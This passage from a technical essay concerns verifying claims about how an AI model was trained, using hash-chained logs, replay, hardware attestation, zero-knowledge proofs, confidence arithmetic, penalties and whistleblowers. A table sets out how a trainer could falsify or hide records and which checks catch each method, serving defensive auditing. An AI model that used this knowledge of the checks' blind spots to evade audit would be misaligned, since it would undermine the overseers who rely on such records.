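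Until someone settles the matter, the claim under attack counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on it. The claim may still be true, since the stolen laptop doesn't prove that anyone forged the log, but a verifier who has only the signature can no longer rely on it. If an independent organization had stored the log's final hash before the theft, that would refute the defeater.

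*Assurance 2.0* (2020) ties confidence to the number and severity of the defeaters, or objections, that the developer has dealt with. A developer could exploit this by listing and refuting fifty easy ones. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, therefore recommend bringing in outside challengers to find flaws.

Recording which claims nobody has tested also helps. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (Huang, 2026) sorts requirements for AI agents into those that the evidence establishes, those that it addresses without establishing, and those that it doesn't address. For model M, the evidence would establish that the released file matches the log. It would address the description of D without establishing it if the only support were the trainer's signature. If nobody had looked into earlier runs, the evidence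 wouldn't address them.

### How much a piece of evidence is worth

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend asking how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false. One measure they use, which the statistician I. J. Good developed from wartime codebreaking, is

log [ P(E | C) / P(E | not C) ]

where C is the claim and E the evidence. A result of zero means that the evidence doesn't help to decide whether the claim is true.

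Let C be the claim that a log was true when the trainer wrote it, and E the fact that all its hashes match. A log that was false from the start would pass this check just as a true one would, so E has probability 1 whether or not C is true. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and its logarithm is zero. Matching hashes are no evidence that the entries were true when written, though they may be strong evidence that nobody altered them later.

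The strength of the evidence from replaying a random 1% of the steps depends on the kind of cheating. A log with 300 false steps would pass only 5% of the time, so an honest log is 20 times as likely to pass. A verifier who initially thought honesty and this kind of cheating equally likely would be 95% confident in the log after it passed. If the alternative were a single false step, the ratio would be 1.01 and confidence would rise from 50% to only 50.3%. A statement such as "we are 95% confident in the log" therefore makes sense only if it specifies the kind of cheating it is meant to rule out.

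### When three supports are really one

Suppose three subclaims must all be true and the verifier is 95% confident in each. If they are independent, confidence in all three together is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 86%

Bloomfield and Rushby once recommended this calculation for combining subclaims. They also gave a more cautious one that adds up the doubts, which here gives 100% − 3 × 5% = 85%. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), they no longer recommend either method for general use, because both ignore why an argument has several subclaims. They still consider both methods appropriate for some steps, such as one about a process in which every stage has to succeed.

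The 86% figure is wrong if the three supports share a root of trust. Suppose they are attestations of the data cleaning, the training and the final test, all from one manufacturer's chips, and the only realistic danger is a 5% chance that the manufacturer's key has leaked. Then either all three can be trusted or none can, so confidence in the whole argument is 95%.

The same dependence greatly weakens the support for a claim when the verifier uses three pieces of evidence for it. If the three were independent, the claim would lose its support only if all of them failed, and the chance of that is 0.05³, or about one in 8,000. With a shared root, the chance is one in 20.

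| | Independent supports | One shared root of trust |
|---|---|---|
| All three must hold | 86% | 95% |
| Any one is enough | 99.99% | 95% |

It is therefore better to combine evidence that could fail for different reasons, such as replay and attestation. Bloomfield and Rushby give a software example in which testing supports a claim with 95% confidence and an analysis of the code supports it with 90%. If the two are independent, the combined confidence is 99.5%. They multiply this by their 90% confidence that the two methods are independent and sufficient, and get 89.5%. This is too pessimistic if independence is the only worry, because the testing alone would still justify 95%. Weighting the two possibilities gives 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%, or about 99%.

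It is easy to overlook that separate pieces of evidence can depend on the same thing. Many signatures on released models use an elliptic curve, and so do the zero-knowledge systems VeriLoRA and zkLLMPoT, so one advance in mathematics could weaken both kinds of evidence. Ten auditors who replay Open-1B would all use the same proprietary library. Three reports about a dataset may all go back to one file that the trainer supplied.

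Sometimes the data show that two checks overlap. Huang compared several checks on 456 recorded runs by customer-service agents. A benchmark's own test and a monitoring program both flagged 161 runs, whereas independent checks would both have flagged about 93. The two agreed more often because they relied on the same labels, so Huang counts them as one source of evidence. Huang also warns that the 49 runs that no check flagged may still contain violations.

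### Where better evidence would help most

Confidence figures for a whole case are rough, but they can show where to spend effort. Suppose a verifier is 99.9%, 99%, 95%, 90% and 70% confident in the five subclaims about model M, in the order of the table. These numbers are invented. If the subclaims are treated as independent, multiplying the figures gives 59% confidence in the whole case. Raising confidence that no update is missing from 95% to 99.9% would increase the total to only 62%, while raising confidence in the description of the data from 70% to 90% would increase it to 76%. The company would therefore gain more from an independent check of its data sources than from stronger cryptography.

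Barrett and colleagues tried the older Assurance 2.0 calculations on part of a case about whether an AI system could assist cyberattacks. To reach 95% confidence in a fragment with seven components, they needed 99.3% confidence in each component. They doubt that anyone can justify such high figures for judgements about uncertain future events, but found that trying to do so can improve a case. Bloomfield and Rushby also give little weight to the calculations' absolute values and use them mainly to compare arguments.

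Assigning the numbers also takes time. Diemert and Weber (2026), in *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, estimate 13 to 26 hours for a case with about 350 elements, depending on the method. They assume five minutes for each judgement about evidence and 30 seconds for each judgement about reasoning, so a dispute over a single dataset could take longer than the whole estimate.

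### Five kinds of misreport

Huang proves a rule that applies well beyond AI agents. If two histories look the same to a checker but the claim is true of only one, the checker can't be right about both. So for each kind of misreport, the verifier has to ask what it would see differently if the trainer had been honest.

**Later alteration.** An altered log no longer matches its original hash, but this helps only if someone outside the company kept that hash.

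The hashes can match even when an entry is false, so the verifier has to check the computation itself by replay, attestation or a zero-knowledge proof.

Replay can expose an update omitted from the middle of a log, but not an unrecorded run or data deleted before the first hash. To find those omissions, the verifier needs another source, such as a register of runs, a device on the network or a copy of the original collection.

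**Different records for different readers.** The company could give a regulator one log and a customer another, each with valid signatures and a consistent chain of hashes. Neither reader can detect this alone, but together they can by comparing two 32-byte roots. If the roots differ and the company signed both for the same run and the same number of entries, the two signatures prove the deception. An append-only log makes this comparison routine, as long as readers check that its operator shows everyone the same version.

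**Collusion.** Two parties who are supposed to check each other can agree on a false account. Adding parties helps only if they are independent and the trainer can't predict who will do the checking. Suppose four of ten auditors are corrupt, and the verifier draws three at random after the trainer has committed to its log. The chance that all three are corrupt is 4/10 × 3/9 × 2/8, or about 3%, but it can be 100% if the trainer chooses the auditors.

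| Misreport | Designs that can catch it | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Later alteration of a log | AF², Atlas, and any other hash chain or signed ledger | Someone independent already holds the final hash |
| Later alteration of a released model | OpenSSF model signing | The signer's key is safe and the algorithm is still secure |
| False entry about a computation | VerifiableFL, Laminator | The chips isolate programs properly, and the manufacturer certifies only genuine keys |
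| | Verde, Open-1B | At least one honest party repeats the false step |
| | Kaizen, ZkAudit | The proof system is secure, including any shared set-up |
| | Training Witnesses | The trainer can't extract the recorder's keys, and there are enough false steps for a random check to hit one |
| Missing update | Replay, Training Witnesses | The check covers the step next to the gap |
| Missing run | K-Veritas | The researcher used K-Veritas for every run |
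| Undeclared computation in a known data centre | Network taps with random challenges, a scheme that nobody has fully built | The taps see all the relevant traffic |
| Data removed before the first hash | Signature by an outside operator on the original collection | The operator is honest and has the full collection |
| Different records for different readers | Append-only logs, shared ledgers | Readers compare what they see |
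| Collusion between participants | VerifiableFL | The chip manufacturer isn't involved |
| Collusion between auditors | Open-1B | Every step has at least one honest auditor |

AF² is named only in the first row, but it can also expose a false entry if another participant has signed a truthful account of the same event. No design in the table can catch an unrecorded run on a machine the verifier doesn't know about.

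### Penalties and whistleblowers

A penalty can make up for a low chance of detection, within limits. *OVIG*'s condition for deposits also works for fines. Without false alarms, fees and saved training costs, it reduces to

pF > (1 − p)G

where p is the chance of getting caught, F the fine, and G what the trainer gains if the cheating goes unnoticed. If a company hides test questions in one batch and a recorder checks 1% of the steps, p is 0.01. For a gain of $1 million, the fine has to exceed $99 million. A small company would go bankrupt long before paying that much, so raising the fine further wouldn't deter it.

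Employees who know about the deception can raise p much more cheaply. If ten people know and each has a 5% chance of reporting it, independently of the others, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Together with the random check, this brings p to about 41%, and a fine of $1.5 million is then enough. The true figure could be far lower, because colleagues may all fear the same manager or have signed the same confidentiality agreement, and one engineer may be able to swap a batch without telling anybody.

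Whistleblowers are useful to a verifier because their evidence doesn't depend on the trainer's keys or on a chip manufacturer. Their silence is much less informative. In the example, whistleblowers are certain to stay silent if the company is honest and have a 60% chance of staying silent if it cheated, so their silence raises the odds that it was honest by a factor of only 1.7.

A tamper-evident log also makes accusations easier to check and protects an honest company against false ones. If an employee says that the company trained on test questions at step 600,000, the auditor can replay that step instead of relying on random sampling to find it. If the employee hands over a file and says it is the real dataset, the auditor can compare its hash with the one in the log. A match shows that the file is the dataset the company committed to. A mismatch could mean that the company used a second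 dataset or that the employee's file is a fake, and replaying a few steps with both files could show which one led to the recorded weights.

Penalties need the same care, because a mismatch may come from a hardware error or another party's false account. Heavy fines for false statements may also lead companies to say less. A trainer who risks $99 million for a wrong answer about test data has good reason to answer "unknown", unless a law or a customer requires a definite claim.

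Some accusations concern events outside the log. An employee might report that the company trained an earlier model on T and used it to choose the settings for M. With no recorded step to replay, the investigator has to question other employees, read internal messages and look for the earlier model's files.
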